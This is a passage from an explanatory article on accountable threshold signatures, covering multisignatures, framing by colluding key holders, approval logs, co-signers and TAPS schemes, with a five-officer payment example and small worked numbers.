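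The finished signature proves that all three took part, but a partial signature is much weaker evidence that any one of them did. Nick, Ruffing and Jin warn that "partial signatures are not signatures" and that an attacker can create one that appears to come from Ana without knowing her private key. Their test for partial signatures is meant only to identify who disrupted a session. If the third officer never signs, two valid-looking partial signatures are poor evidence that the other two approved.

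### Merging signatures after the fact

Schnorr signers have to coordinate while they sign, because each needs the joint commitment before responding. BLS signatures, named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, don't need nonces, so the signers don't have to exchange messages.

To sign an order M, Ana hashes it to an element H(M) of a suitable mathematical group and raises that to the power of her private key x_A. Her signature is H(M)^x_A. To check it, the bank uses a pairing, a function e that takes two group elements and lets an exponent move from one to the other:

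e(H(M)^x_A, g) = e(H(M), g^x_A).

The bank can compute the left side from the signature and the right side from Ana's public key, g^x_A, so it can test whether both contain the same exponent without learning it.

If Ben and Chloe sign the same order, anyone can multiply the three signatures to get H(M)^(x_A + x_B + x_C), which is a valid BLS signature under the product of the three public keys. The combiner attaches the list of names. The bank multiplies the corresponding keys and checks the combined signature once, computing two pairings however many people signed.

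Rogue-key attacks work here too, by the same algebra. Boldyreva relied on proofs of knowledge to stop them, while *BLS Multi-Signatures With Public-Key Aggregation* (Boneh, Drijvers and Neven, 2018) uses the weights from MuSig. A simpler defence is for each signer to put their own public key in front of the message, but then the signers are signing different messages and the bank can no longer use the quick check.

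Micali and colleagues left open the problem of finding a provably secure scheme, better than a plain list of signatures, in which the set of signers could be decided after the signatures arrived. Boldyreva's scheme solved it. Her signers don't need to know who else is signing, a requirement that her security definition drops.

With BLS, a combiner who receives signatures from Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev can publish a multisignature made from any three of them, leaving out the fourth. The officers can prevent this by including the list of signers in the text they sign, as in the 2001 model, but then they have to agree on the list beforehand. BLS lets the company choose whether to include the list, whereas the Schnorr scheme of Micali and colleagues builds it into every signature.

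A bank can easily store five public keys, but storage is harder for a verifier with a very large number of possible signers, because it may need any combination of their keys to compute the joint key for a signature. The 2018 paper *Compact Multi-signatures* gave the first scheme in which both the public key and the signature stay short, apart from the list of signers. It works for groups such as 50 of 100, which have too many possible quorums to put in a tree. All the members must run a one-round protocol when they set up their keys, but they can then sign without interacting.

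In *Accountable Multi-Signatures with Constant Size Public Keys*, Boneh, Partap and Waters removed the setup protocol. Each signer generates a key pair alone. A public computation then turns the complete list of public keys into a long key for the combiner and a short one for the verifier. The short key is a single group element, and the verifier can use it to check a signature by any subgroup of the signers, so the verifier can delete the list. Tracing a signature only requires reading the names attached to it, because the check has already tied the signature to those names.

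Other researchers shortened the verifier's key by having the combiner compute the joint key and prove that it did so correctly. Boneh, Partap and Waters point out that those schemes, as designed, can't trace a signature to its signers. The schemes can be made accountable, but this makes the signature longer.

### What the guarantee covers

Boneh, Partap and Rotem express the guarantee as a game. The attacker can obtain any number of officers' private keys and ask the other officers to sign orders he chooses. He then produces a signature on an order. He wins if the signature is valid and the tracing algorithm names someone whose key he doesn't hold and who did not sign that order. In an accountable scheme, no efficient attacker has more than a negligible chance of winning.

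This holds however many officers are corrupt. The threshold, by contrast, protects the company's money against at most two corrupt officers. If Ana, Ben and Chloe conspire, the signature scheme doesn't stop them from paying themselves $2 million, because the bank requires only three signatures. But even if Dev joins them, accountability still protects Eve, the one honest officer, because the four can't produce a signature that blames her.

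The four conspirators can choose which three of their names appear on the signature. Boneh, Partap and Rotem's definition allows this because it requires only that the traced set be part of the set that signed. An investigator who traces the fraudulent payment to Ana, Ben and Chloe can infer that their keys were used, but not that Dev was uninvolved.

In schemes where people sign only the order, an honest officer's signature can also be combined with those of people she didn't expect. If Eve approves the payment believing that Ana and Ben have checked it, a combiner can pair her signature with Chloe's and Dev's. This doesn't count as framing, because Eve did sign the order, but it would under the 2001 definition, because she never agreed to that list of signers.

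Stolen keys are a larger gap. A thief who copies Ana's private key from her laptop can make signatures that trace to Ana, and this doesn't count as a failure in the game because the attacker holds her key. With listed signatures, the thief can keep signing as Ana until the company replaces her public key. The cryptography only rules out the possibility that Ana's colleagues put her name on the payment without her key or her signature. Micali and colleagues also assume that the verifier has the signers' authentic public keys, so their guarantee doesn't cover a key registered under the wrong name.

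### Ethereum

Ethereum, a large public blockchain, relies on participants called validators, who deposit money as a stake and vote on which blocks of transactions to accept. A validator votes by signing a statement called an attestation. According to Boneh, Partap and Rotem, Ethereum uses an accountable threshold signature, which identifies its signers, because it needs to know whom to punish when an attesting validator misbehaves. The punishment, called slashing, takes money from that validator's stake.

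Proof-of-stake blockchains mostly use BLS multisignatures, as Boneh, Partap and Waters note. In *Subset-optimized BLS Multi-signature with Key Aggregation*, Baldimtsi, Chalkias and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which the full set of possible signers is fixed and known, and any subset can sign a message. BLS suits this arrangement well because validators can sign without communicating with one another, someone else can merge their signatures later, and the merged signature still identifies everyone whose signature it includes.

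Slashing requires less information than the company would need. The stake is tied to a key, so the network can fine the key's owner without identifying either the owner or the person who used the key. If a thief signs with a stolen key, the fine still comes out of the owner's deposit, which at least gives owners a reason to guard their keys.

Some offences are also visible in the signatures themselves. If a validator signs two contradictory votes, the two signatures are enough to prove the offence. But a fraudulent $2 million payment carries the same kind of signatures as an honest one, so someone has to discover the fraud by other means before the signers' names are useful.

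## Can records kept beside a threshold signature identify the signers?

The company may still prefer FROST to a multisignature, either because its bank accepts only one ordinary signature per order or because it doesn't want outsiders to see which officers approve its payments. It could keep its own record of who signed each payment. That record must be reliable even when three officers conspire, since three can approve a fraudulent payment.

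### Putting the signers' names in the message

The simplest idea is to include the approvers' names in the message before signing it. For example, the officers use the threshold key to sign "pay this supplier $2 million, approved by Ana, Ben and Chloe". Nobody can change the names afterwards without invalidating the signature.

The signers write the list themselves, so it may be false. Micali and colleagues call such a list a "non-solution" and give the example of a rule that requires three of six people to sign. Signers a, b and c can list d, e and f instead, and the signature will still be valid. Every quorum signs with the same key, so the bank can't tell who wrote the list.

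Under the company's rule, a false list of signers must include at least one actual signer, because any two groups of three officers out of five overlap. If Ana, Ben and Chloe sign but write "Chloe, Dev and Eve", Chloe's name is correct. Micali and colleagues point out that this overlap occurs whenever the threshold is more than half the group, but an investigator still can't tell which name is correct. In general, when t of n officers must sign, at least 2t − n of the t names listed are correct. A four-of-five rule would guarantee three correct names out of four.

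An honest officer in the quorum can refuse to sign a false list, but only if she knows who her co-signers are. In FROST, she learns this from the combiner. Suppose the officers hold positions 1 to 5 on the parabola, in alphabetical order, and Eve believes the payment is fine. Ben and Chloe control the combiner. They tell Eve's device that her co-signers are Ana and Dev, and they make up the nonce commitments for both.

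Eve's weight is the product of j/(j − i) over her two partners. With Ana and Dev it is 1/(1 − 5) · 4/(4 − 5) = 1, and with Ben and Chloe it is 2/(2 − 5) · 3/(3 − 5) = 1, so her signature share works in either quorum. Ben and Chloe can add their own contributions to it and get a valid signature on a message that lists Ana, Dev and Eve.

This is a coincidence of the numbering. For the other four officers, every pair of partners gives a different weight, so the same substitution fails. Eve's device could detect the trick if every officer had to sign their commitments with a personal key. Without such keys, three conspirators can always falsify the list, and two can sometimes do so if they control the combiner.

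### Keeping the signature shares

The combiner could instead store each officer's commitments and signature share. It can test each share against that officer's public verification share, so a stored share looks like evidence that the officer's key share was used.

This evidence is good against two conspirators. Ben and Chloe could deceive Eve about her co-signers, but they couldn't produce a share that passes Ana's test, because they don't know Ana's key share. To detect a forged share, the combiner or an auditor would have to test the shares individually, which RFC 9591 doesn't always require.

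A full quorum can get around the tests because its members can work out the other officers' key shares. In the small example, where any two of three officers can sign, Ana's key share is 10 and Ben's is 2. These are the values of a line at positions 1 and 2, modulo 11. The line changes by 2 − 10 = −8 from one position to the next, which equals 3 modulo 11. Its value at position 3 is therefore 2 + 3 = 5, which is Chloe's key share. Ana and Ben can calculate it without access to Chloe's device.

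Suppose Ana and Ben sign a payment and want the record to show Ana and Chloe. The challenge is 3 and the nonces are 2 and 3, as before. Ana computes her share as though Chloe were her partner and gets 2 + 3·7·10 = 212, which is 3 modulo 11. They compute Chloe's share as 3 + 3·5·5 = 78, which is 1 modulo 11.

The combiner tests Chloe's supposed share using her verification share, 2^5, which is 9 modulo 23. The left side of the test is 2^1 = 2, and the right side, 2^3·9^(3·5), is also 2 modulo 23. The two shares add up to 4, and the signature is the same as in the earlier example. Every check passes, and Ben does not appear in the record.

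The same thing works for any threshold. A group of t holders has enough points to determine the whole polynomial, so they can calculate its value at every other holder's position. If S is the set of conspirators, the key share at position j is

f(j) = Σ sᵢ · Π (j − m)/(i − m),

where the sum runs over each i in S and the product over every other m in S. Under the company's three-of-five rule, Dev's key share is s_A − 3s_B + 3s_C and Eve's is 3s_A − 8s_B + 6s_C. Ana, Ben and Chloe don't even have to show one another their key shares to frame Dev. Each can multiply their own key share by the right number, add a random nonce, and contribute the result to a signature share in Dev's name.

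FROST's binding factors tie the signature to the list of commitments, so signers who conspire to frame others have to decide whom to blame before they sign. In the simpler scheme without binding factors, they could rewrite the record afterwards.

Stored shares therefore can't prove who signed when a full quorum may have colluded. If the file contains a share in Dev's name, he can truthfully say that Ana, Ben and Chloe could have calculated it. Ana can likewise say that Ben, Chloe and Dev could have calculated hers. An investigator can't tell from the shares which of them is lying.

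Li, Hwang and Lee examined conspiracy attacks on an early threshold scheme in *Remark on the threshold RSA signature scheme* (1994). In a later paper, *Threshold-Multisignature Schemes where Suspected Forgery Implies Traceability of Adversarial Shareholders*, they stated that t or more colluding holders can impersonate any other set of holders, and argued that this encourages collusion.

In the more recent *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, Boneh, Partap and Rotem study threshold decryption, in which t holders must cooperate to read an encrypted message. They consider holders who sell their key shares and a whistleblower who reports what the buyer received. They note that in common schemes any t holders can derive everyone else's key share, so they could sell shares that belong to innocent people. The argument depends only on how the key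 is split, so it also applies to signing.

Li and colleagues tried to prevent such framing by masking the key shares. A trusted dealer adds a secret random number to each share before handing it out. In the small example, masks of 4 and 6 would turn Ana's 10 into 3 and Ben's 2 into 8. A line through these two numbers would give 2 for Chloe, but with a mask of 1, her number is actually 6. The dealer also publishes g raised to the power of each mask, which lets a verifier cancel the masks of the listed signers.

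The verifier needs the list of signers and their published masks, so the bank's existing software can't check the result as an ordinary signature. The dealer also knows all the shares, so it could frame anyone.

Li and colleagues also proposed a version without a dealer, but Guo (2004), in *Cryptanalysis of Threshold-Multisignature schemes*, found that n − t + 1 colluding members could control the group's secret key and sign without anyone else. Honest members couldn't detect this. In a three-of-five scheme, the attack takes three members, the same as the threshold, but in a four-of-five scheme it takes only two. Other attempts at traceable threshold signatures had the original problem too. *A New (t, n) Threshold Signature Scheme Withstanding the Conspiracy Attack* (2005) describes a scheme by Wang and Li in which t members could still impersonate t others.

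A more dependable fix is for each device to sign its commitments and signature share with its officer's separate identity key, as Bacho and colleagues do to guard against false accusations. The identity keys are unrelated, so Ana, Ben and Chloe can't calculate Dev's from their own.

Komlo and Goldberg assume that participants can identify who sent each value, and suggest login tokens or TLS certificates for this. With these, the combiner knows whose device is connected, but the share itself normally carries no signature. An auditor would therefore have to take the combiner's word for where a stored share came from. If the share is signed with Dev's identity key, the signature is evidence that the auditor can check directly.

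### Signing a personal approval first

If every officer needs an identity key anyway, the company can use these keys more directly by having each approver first sign the payment order with their own. The company's software stores these approvals in a log, and the officers then use the threshold key to make the signature for the bank. The bank sees one ordinary signature, while the company's auditors can check the log to see who approved.

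The officers have to approve the exact order that the threshold key will sign. Otherwise, malware could collect three approvals for a payment to the supplier's account and substitute a different account before the final signature. *ChainIT Transaction Truth* (Tacl, Koepp and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to prevent this. The paper is a company's account of its own payment architecture, parts of which are still proposals.

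In this design, software writes the payer, payee, amount, fees, expiry time and other details in a fixed format and hashes the result. The format is fixed because "2,000,000" and "2000000.00" would have different hashes. Every approver approves the same hash. The signing system then recomputes the hash from the order it receives and signs only if the two match. The order also contains a one-time number, so nobody can use the same approvals to pay the supplier twice.

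When the officers follow this procedure, the log identifies the approvers as reliably as a list of personal signatures would. The officers should keep copies of the approvals, because an administrator could make an authorised payment look unauthorised by deleting a log entry.

The log can miss signatures because the threshold key works whether or not the approvals exist. Ana, Ben and Chloe could sign out of band by running FROST on their own laptops, with one of them as combiner, and then send the signed order to the bank. The bank would accept it, but the log would have no entry for it.

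Li and colleagues described the same situation in their paper on traceable signatures. In their example, a system logs every message submitted for signing, and a valid signature later turns up on a message missing from the log. The threshold schemes of the time offered no way to find out who had signed it.

The company can at least detect the problem by comparing its bank statement with its log. If the $2 million payment has no log entry, someone probably used at least three key shares outside the procedure. Each officer belongs to six of the ten possible quorums, so Dev and Eve are as much under suspicion as the three who signed. A thief with copies of three key shares or a fault that erased the entry would leave the same evidence.

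The log is therefore most useful for mistakes and for frauds in which at least one approver was deceived and followed the rules. Any three officers who plan a theft together can avoid the log. In that case, a tracing key could help an auditor identify the quorum from the signature itself. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) studies ways for colluders to report one another.

### When the approvers don't hold the key shares

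In the example so far, the same five officers have approved payments and held the key shares. A company can separate these jobs. Tacl and colleagues point out that the officers who approve a transfer may hold no key shares, and that the parties who hold the shares may have no legal authority to approve anything.

Suppose the officers approve payments on their phones, using personal keys, while three servers hold shares of the threshold key. Any two servers can sign. The company's IT department runs one, a wallet provider runs another, and a backup firm runs the third. If Ana, Ben and Chloe approve the $2 million payment and the IT department's and wallet provider's servers sign it, the three officers are the approval quorum and the two servers are the signing quorum.

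A signature that identified its quorum would now reveal only which servers took part. This would help the company find a compromised server, but the board would still need the personal approvals to learn who approved the payment.

The separation also changes who can sign out-of-band. The officers hold no key shares, so even all five together can't do it, but two corrupt server administrators can do it without any officer. An administrator who can log in to two of the servers can do it alone. The company's three-of-five approval rule protects against this only if the servers check the approvals and the administrators can't switch off the check.

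Tacl and colleagues require both quorums for every payment. A valid signature doesn't show that three officers approved, and the bank won't accept three valid approvals in place of a signature.

### A co-signer that checks the log

The company could prevent out-of-band signing by making one machine a compulsory co-signer and programming it to sign only if the log contains the necessary approvals. Ordinary t-of-n sharing doesn't make any one holder compulsory, since any t holders can sign without the others, so the company would have to split the key in two stages.

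In the small example, the private key is 7. The co-signer could hold 4, while the officers share the remaining 3 using a line whose value at 0 is 3. Any two officers can jointly use the 3, but they also need the co-signer's 4 to sign. Schnorr responses are sums, so the co-signer can add its contribution to theirs, and the result is an ordinary signature under the same public key. With keys of realistic size, the officers can't guess the co-signer's part.

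When the purchasing agent proposes the $2 million payment, the officers record their approvals in the log. The co-signer contributes to the signature only after checking that three registered officers have signed this exact order and that nobody has used these approvals before.

The company could also build the check into the hardware that holds the key shares. In the ChainIT design, signing requires a short-lived, single-use credential that authorises one exact transaction. The signing software runs in AWS Nitro Enclaves, which isolate it from the rest of the machine and can produce a statement identifying the software inside. Somebody still has to decide whether that software is correct.

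In an older proposal with a similar structure, *Threshold signature scheme resistible for conspiracy attack* (2006), Chung, Liu and colleagues tried to stop conspiracies by controlling who could issue the group's signatures. They acknowledged that their method's need for a "secretary" to issue the signatures was a flaw. A compulsory co-signer has the same role, and the company has to trust whoever runs it.

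That operator can't steal the money alone, because the officers hold the other part of the key. But three officers and the operator can sign without a log entry. The three officers may also be able to do this with help from someone who can change the co-signer's software. Someone who registers the officers' personal keys could instead help by registering false keys for Dev and Eve. The co-signer would then accept approvals forged in their names, and the log would falsely record that they had approved.

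If the servers hold all the key shares, the person who registers keys is even more dangerous. That person could register three false officers and approve a payment alone, and the servers would sign it.

The co-signer can also block every payment if its operator refuses to cooperate or the machine fails. The company will want a backup of the co-signer's part of the key or an emergency procedure that works without it. Either one could let the officers bypass the log, so the company also has to trust whoever guards the backup.

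A co-signer is the kind of trusted third party that Micali and colleagues wanted to avoid, but it gives investigators people to question. If a payment appears without a log entry, someone must have used the co-signer's part of the key, so investigators can start with the co-signer's operator and the people who guard its backup. They still can't tell from the signature which three officers helped.

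## Can signers be hidden from the public but known to an auditor?

A company can avoid relying on a log by putting the approvers' names inside the signature, encrypted so that only an auditor can read them. Boneh and Komlo proposed this in 2022 and called it a threshold, accountable and private signature, or TAPS. A TAPS shows the public only that enough officers signed. Anyone with a secret tracing key can find out which ones.

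### Five algorithms

A TAPS consists of five algorithms.

- KeyGen takes the number of officers and the threshold. It produces a public key for the bank, a signing key for each officer, a key for the combiner, and the tracing key.
- Sign uses one officer's signing key to produce a signature share on the payment order.
- Combine uses the combiner's key to turn three shares into a finished signature.
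- Verify uses the public key to accept or reject the signature.
- Trace uses the tracing key to produce a list of signers, or reports failure.

The signing keys protect the company's money and the officers' reputations, as they do in an identifiable multisignature.

The combiner's key and the tracing key protect only privacy. Under Boneh and Komlo's security definition, an attacker who has both keys and any number of signing keys still must not be able to frame anyone or make a valid signature that can't be traced.

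With a TAPS, the combiner doesn't need to keep a log. Even if Ana, Ben and Chloe steal the combiner's key and produce a signature without the combiner, any signature the bank accepts will trace to them.

Even if all five officers pooled their signing keys, they couldn't work out from those keys which three had approved a payment. However, the three who approved it may recognise the signature later from the random numbers they used.

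### Encrypting a signature and proving what is inside

Boneh and Komlo's general construction starts with a multisignature that identifies its signers. Ana, Ben and Chloe sign the payment order, and the combiner encrypts the resulting multisignature with the tracer's public key. The bank can't read the encrypted signature, so it needs some assurance that the combiner encrypted a valid one.

A zero-knowledge proof can provide this. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The Schnorr method from earlier works this way if the verifier picks the challenge after seeing the signer's commitment. In the small example, where the private key is 7 and the nonce is 5, the correct response modulo 11 is 4 if the challenge is 3, and 0 if the challenge is 4. Someone who could give both responses could subtract them to get the key, since 0 − 4 is 7 modulo 11. A signer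 who can answer any challenge must therefore know the key, but a single response doesn't reveal it because the nonce masks it. The signer can also compute the challenge with a hash function instead of waiting for the verifier to pick it, and then send the whole proof in one message.

Similar proofs exist for much more complicated statements. Here, the combiner proves that the ciphertext contains a multisignature that is valid for the payment order and uses the company's registered keys. The bank learns nothing about which of those keys were used.

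The construction also has to hide the threshold. An identifiable scheme's public key can reveal the threshold, so the TAPS public key contains only a commitment to that key, which fixes its value without revealing it. The combiner pads every multisignature to the same length before encrypting it, because a longer ciphertext could suggest more signers.

Finally, the combiner signs the ciphertext and the proof with its own key. If Dev wanted to know who approved the $2 million, he could alter the ciphertext slightly, present it as a different signature, and ask the auditor to trace it. With some kinds of encryption, the answer would reveal information about who signed the original. To prevent this, the tracing algorithm rejects anything without a valid signature from the combiner.

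This recipe works with any secure identifiable threshold signature, but Boneh and Komlo call it inefficient. The combiner must prove a complicated statement, and the shortest proofs depend on strong mathematical assumptions.

### Two versions built from Schnorr signatures

Schnorr signatures make the proof simpler because the combiner has to encrypt only the response. Anyone who had the response could test it against the joint key of every possible quorum to find the one that signed. The commitment can stay public because it is a product of random numbers and reveals nothing about the quorum.

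The combiner hides the response with ElGamal encryption. Suppose the tracing key is 10, so the tracer's public key is 2^10, which is 12 modulo 23. The combiner computes 2^3 = 8 from the response and picks a random number, say 2. It publishes 2^2 = 4 and 8·12^2, which is 2 modulo 23. To decrypt this pair, the tracer computes 4^10, which is 6 modulo 23, and divides 2 by 6 modulo 23 to get 8 again.

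The tracer then looks for a quorum whose joint key gives 8. The joint key of Ana, Ben and Chloe is 4, and 3·4^3 is 8 modulo 23, so their quorum matches. If Dev's public key is 9 and Eve's is 3, none of the other nine quorums gives 8. The challenge is the same for every quorum because the hash covers all five officers' keys but not the names of the three signers. The names are left out because the bank has to be able to compute the challenge without knowing who signed.

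For the proof, the combiner represents the quorum as 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, with a 1 for each officer who signed. It proves that the response fits the keys marked 1 and that the ciphertext contains this response. It also proves that the five numbers add up to the threshold, which the public key contains in encrypted form, and that each number is either 0 or 1. Without this last check, Ana could use 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, which also adds up to three, and compute a matching response alone by counting her own key three times.

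Boneh and Komlo construct the proof in two ways. One uses a Sigma protocol, a three-message proof like the Schnorr example above. The other uses Bulletproofs, which produces shorter proofs. In the table, n is the number of possible signers and e is a batch size that the designer chooses. Group elements are values like public keys, while scalars are values like private keys.

| | Sigma protocol | Bulletproofs |
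|---|---|---|
| Public key | 2n + 4 group elements | n + n/e group elements, plus a constant |
| Signature | n + 4 group elements and 2n + 5 scalars | n/e group elements plus a number that grows with log n, and 4 scalars |
| Time to verify | grows with n | grows with n |
| Time to trace | grows with n | grows with n·2^(e/2) |

With five officers, a Sigma signature contains nine group elements and fifteen scalars, plus the combiner's own signature. Each officer's 0 or 1 is encrypted separately, so the tracer can decrypt all five and identify the quorum without searching.

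The Bulletproofs version saves space by representing several officers with one number. If Ana counts as 1, Ben as 2, Chloe as 4, Dev as 8 and Eve as 16, then the quorum of Ana, Ben and Chloe is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. Decryption gives the tracer g^7, and he has to find the exponent. With five officers this is easy, because there are only 32 possibilities. Boneh and Komlo suggest batches of 40, which have about a trillion possibilities, but a standard shortcut finds the exponent in roughly a million steps. For large groups, the signatures are about 40 times shorter than with the Sigma protocol.

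Neither version produces an ordinary Schnorr signature. The bank would have to install software that checks the proof and the combiner's signature, so the company would lose one of the main advantages of FROST.

### Testing a suspected quorum

Boneh and Komlo also suggest a weaker feature called quorum confirmation, which allows signatures too short to encode the quorum. The investigator names a suspected quorum and uses the tracing key to check whether it made the signature. Signature size in their Bulletproofs version can then grow only logarithmically with the number of signers, and other proof systems could keep it constant.

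Requiring an auditor to suspect someone before confirming who signed gives officers little protection from open-ended searches in a small company, because an auditor who can test one quorum can test all ten and find the right one. Under the 15-of-30 rule mentioned earlier, an exhaustive search could take about 155 million tests, so having suspects would help an investigator more.

### Who should hold the tracing key?

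If the company publishes the tracing key, anyone can identify the signers, as with an identifiable multisignature. Destroying the key prevents everyone, including the auditor, from identifying them, as with a private threshold signature.

Keeping or destroying the tracing key affects old signatures as well as new ones. On a public blockchain, a leaked key would reveal the quorum behind every past payment, and the company couldn't undo this by changing the key. Destroying the key would permanently hide the identities of any officers who had approved a fraud.

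Suppose the company gives the key to its finance director. This may work well if the suspect is Ben, but if the finance director arranged the fraud, he can refuse to trace the payment or say he has lost the key. He can also secretly look up who approved any other payment, which might matter to an officer who had refused one of his requests.

He can't use the tracing key to frame Dev by forging a signature, but he might lie about what the tracing found. The formal definition requires only a list of names, so the board should ask for evidence. In the general recipe, the tracer can hand over the decrypted multisignature, which the board can check against the officers' public keys. In the Schnorr versions, decryption produces only a number like the 8 above, and a dishonest tracer could calculate a number that fits any quorum he wanted to blame. For these versions, the board should insist on a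 zero-knowledge proof that he decrypted the ciphertext correctly.

Boneh and Komlo suggest keeping the tracing key in a "safety deposit box" or splitting it among several parties. A box doesn't help much if management controls access to it. Splitting the key among people whom management can't dismiss seems better for this company.

For example, the outside auditor, a lawyer for the board's audit committee, and a trustee could hold shares of the tracing key, so that any two of them could trace a signature. If the key is 10, a dealer could use the line 10 + 3x to give them shares of 2, 5 and 8, modulo 11. To trace the signature above, the auditor computes 4^2 = 16 and the lawyer computes 4^5 = 12, modulo 23. Their Lagrange coefficients are 2 and −1, so they calculate 16^2/12 = 6, the number they need to decrypt the ciphertext. They never reassemble the tracing key, and the 6 doesn't help them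 trace a different payment.

Two custodians could still conspire to spy on the officers, and two could also block an investigation by refusing to cooperate. The company also has to create the keys safely. If its IT department runs KeyGen on one computer, that computer holds the tracing key and all the officers' signing keys. Boneh and Komlo say that the officers, combiner and tracer can run a joint protocol instead, so that each learns only their own key.

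Researchers have also limited tracing in group signatures, where one member signs anonymously on behalf of a group. *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025) describes an earlier approach called traceable signatures. A group manager gives a trusted investigator a secret value for one suspect, which lets the investigator identify all of that suspect's signatures without exposing other members. This would suit an investigation of everything Ana had signed. A TAPS is better suited to the company's usual situation, where it has a suspicious payment and needs to find out who approved it.

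### Requiring other people to approve a trace

Two follow-up designs are meant to keep the tracer from acting alone. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes DeTAPS, which distributes both combining and tracing. It runs on a consortium blockchain, which a group of authorised organisations maintains. The blockchain's consensus process selects a computer to do each job, so an attacker can't easily predict which one to break into.

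The selected computer combines or traces signatures inside an enclave, a protected part of the processor that the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. DeTAPS uses Intel's SGX2 enclaves, which are meant to hide the threshold and the signers even from the organisations running the computers. This privacy therefore depends on Intel's hardware.

Tracing also requires the help of several notaries, whom the signers choose before signing. The enclave encrypts the signature so that the tracer can't open it without them. A searchable index lets the notaries find the signatures assigned to them without revealing their identities to the public.

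The researchers built a prototype with Python and an Ethereum network. They report that combining shares from five signers takes 86 milliseconds per signature in the enclave and that tracing with five notaries takes 38 milliseconds. Verifying a 10-kilobyte message takes about 10 milliseconds. These times cover only computation, not the hours or days a notary might take to decide whether to cooperate.

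Some of the same researchers dropped the blockchain and enclaves in HiTAPS, a design with one combiner and one tracer (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024, *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses*). The signers secretly choose a set of witnesses. The combiner encrypts the signature so that the tracer needs the witnesses' help, then adds another layer of encryption for each witness. It posts the results on a public bulletin board with tags that only the right witnesses can recognise. The combiner must share a secret key with every witness to do this.

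The paper's scheme is meant to hide the witnesses from the combiner, but the combiner decrypts the list of witnesses to find out whose keys to use. A company should therefore assume that a dishonest combiner could identify the witnesses.

In tests with five signers and five witnesses, HiTAPS took 217 milliseconds to combine a signature and 370 to trace one. A version that merges the witnesses' ciphertexts reduced the combining time to 137 milliseconds.

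Both designs restrain a nosy tracer, but they let the signers choose who must consent to tracing, which is a serious drawback for fraud investigations. Ana, Ben and Chloe could choose friends who will refuse. DeTAPS includes a proof that the notaries come from a registered list, which helps only if everyone on the list is independent. The signers also know whom to bribe, even if nobody else does. The company would do better with custodians whom the board appoints in advance if it wants to investigate its own management.

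### Quantum computers and practical use

Unlike a FROST signature, a TAPS contains encrypted information about its quorum. Someone could copy the company's signatures from a blockchain today, wait for a quantum computer powerful enough to break ElGamal encryption, and then use it to find out who approved every payment.

In 2024, cryptographers published the first TAPS designed to resist quantum computers. Its security depends on lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in grids with very many dimensions. Nobody knows how to solve these efficiently, even with a quantum computer. The design combines a lattice-based signature, which identifies its signers, with a proof that enough group members took part. A signature for a group of 32 takes about 42 kilobytes.

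*PLATRS* (2026) uses lattices to build a related scheme, an accountable ring signature for permissioned blockchains. Such a signature hides one signer within a group but lets an authority trace that signer. It doesn't show that three officers approved a payment, so the company couldn't use it in place of a TAPS.

*Threshold Signatures With Verifiably Timed Combining and Message-Dependent Tracing*, a 2025 paper from the HiTAPS team, also restricts the tracer by making tracing depend on the message.

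No company or blockchain appears to have announced that it uses a TAPS. Ordinary threshold signatures are closer to standardisation. The submissions to NIST's call for threshold schemes include Mithril and Quorus, both threshold versions of ML-DSA, NIST's lattice-based signature standard. The DeTAPS researchers have released their code, but a company that wanted to use it for real payments would have to turn the research prototype into a secure product and persuade its bank to accept the signatures.

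## What does each design cost?

A TAPS signature for the company's five officers takes 832 bytes, 13 times the size of a FROST signature. The extra size would hardly matter to a bank that handles a few large payments a day. It matters more on a blockchain, where many computers store every signature and the sender usually pays for the space.

### Size and speed

The table compares the designs under the company's 3-of-5 rule and under an 11-of-15 rule. Where a cell holds two numbers, the first is for 3-of-5. The table counts each group element or scalar in the Schnorr and ECDSA designs as 32 bytes and ignores an extra byte that some formats add. The BLS figures assume a widely used curve, BLS12-381, with 48-byte signatures and 96-byte public keys. Ethereum swaps these two lengths to keep its public keys short.

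| Design | Signature (bytes) | Public key (bytes) | Work to verify | Signing rounds | Special software for the bank? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FROST | 64 / 64 | 32 / 32 | One ordinary check | 2 | No |
| Threshold ECDSA | 64 / 64 | 32 / 32 | One ordinary check | 2 to 8 | No |
| Separate Schnorr signatures | 192 / 704 | 160 / 480 | 3 / 11 ordinary checks | 1 | Only a rule that counts signatures |
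| MuSig2 with a list of signers | 65 / 66 | 160 / 480 | Combine 3 / 11 keys, then one check | 2 | Yes |
| MuSig2 with a tree of quorums | 224 / 448 | 32 / 32 | One check and about 4 / 11 hashes | 2 | Yes |
| BLS with a list of signers | 49 / 50 | 480 / 1,440 | Combine 3 / 11 keys, then two pairings | 1 | Yes |
| TAPS (Sigma protocol) | 832 / 1,792 | 448 / 1,088 | A proof that grows with n | 2 or 3 | Yes |

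The signature sizes come from this arithmetic:

- Separate signatures take 3 × 64 = 192 bytes or 11 × 64 = 704.
- A list of signers needs one bit per officer. Five bits fit in one byte and fifteen fit in two, so MuSig2 takes 64 + 1 or 64 + 2 bytes, and BLS takes 48 + 1 or 48 + 2.
- With a tree, the signers add their 32-byte joint key and up to 4 or 11 hashes of 32 bytes each. This gives 64 + 32 + 128 = 224 bytes or 64 + 32 + 352 = 448.
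- Boneh and Komlo's formula for a TAPS gives n + 4 group elements and 2n + 5 scalars, or 3n + 9 values in all, plus the combiner's 64-byte signature. This comes to 24 × 32 + 64 = 832 bytes or 54 × 32 + 64 = 1,792.

The tree is a poor choice for five officers because its signatures are longer than three separate ones. With fifteen officers, its signatures are about a third shorter than separate ones. In both cases the bank needs to store only a 32-byte public key, while the designs with a list require it to store every officer's key.

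The short-key scheme of Boneh, Partap and Waters adds only one group element to the BLS signature, but preparing its keys takes time proportional to n². If the verifier stores about √n elements instead of one, this time falls to about n^1.5. That reduction might matter for a blockchain with thousands of validators, but a company with fifteen officers doesn't need it.

When the signers are people, the number of signing rounds can matter more than the number of bytes. With BLS or separate signatures, Ana can approve the $2 million payment in the morning and Chloe can approve it from another time zone that night. FROST and MuSig2 allow nearly the same flexibility if the devices exchange nonce commitments beforehand, but someone must then decide in advance which devices will take part.

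### The minimum cost of naming a quorum

As mentioned earlier, four bits are enough to identify one of the ten possible quorums under the 3-of-5 rule. Boneh, Partap and Rotem give the general minimum as

⌈log₂ C(n, t)⌉ bits,

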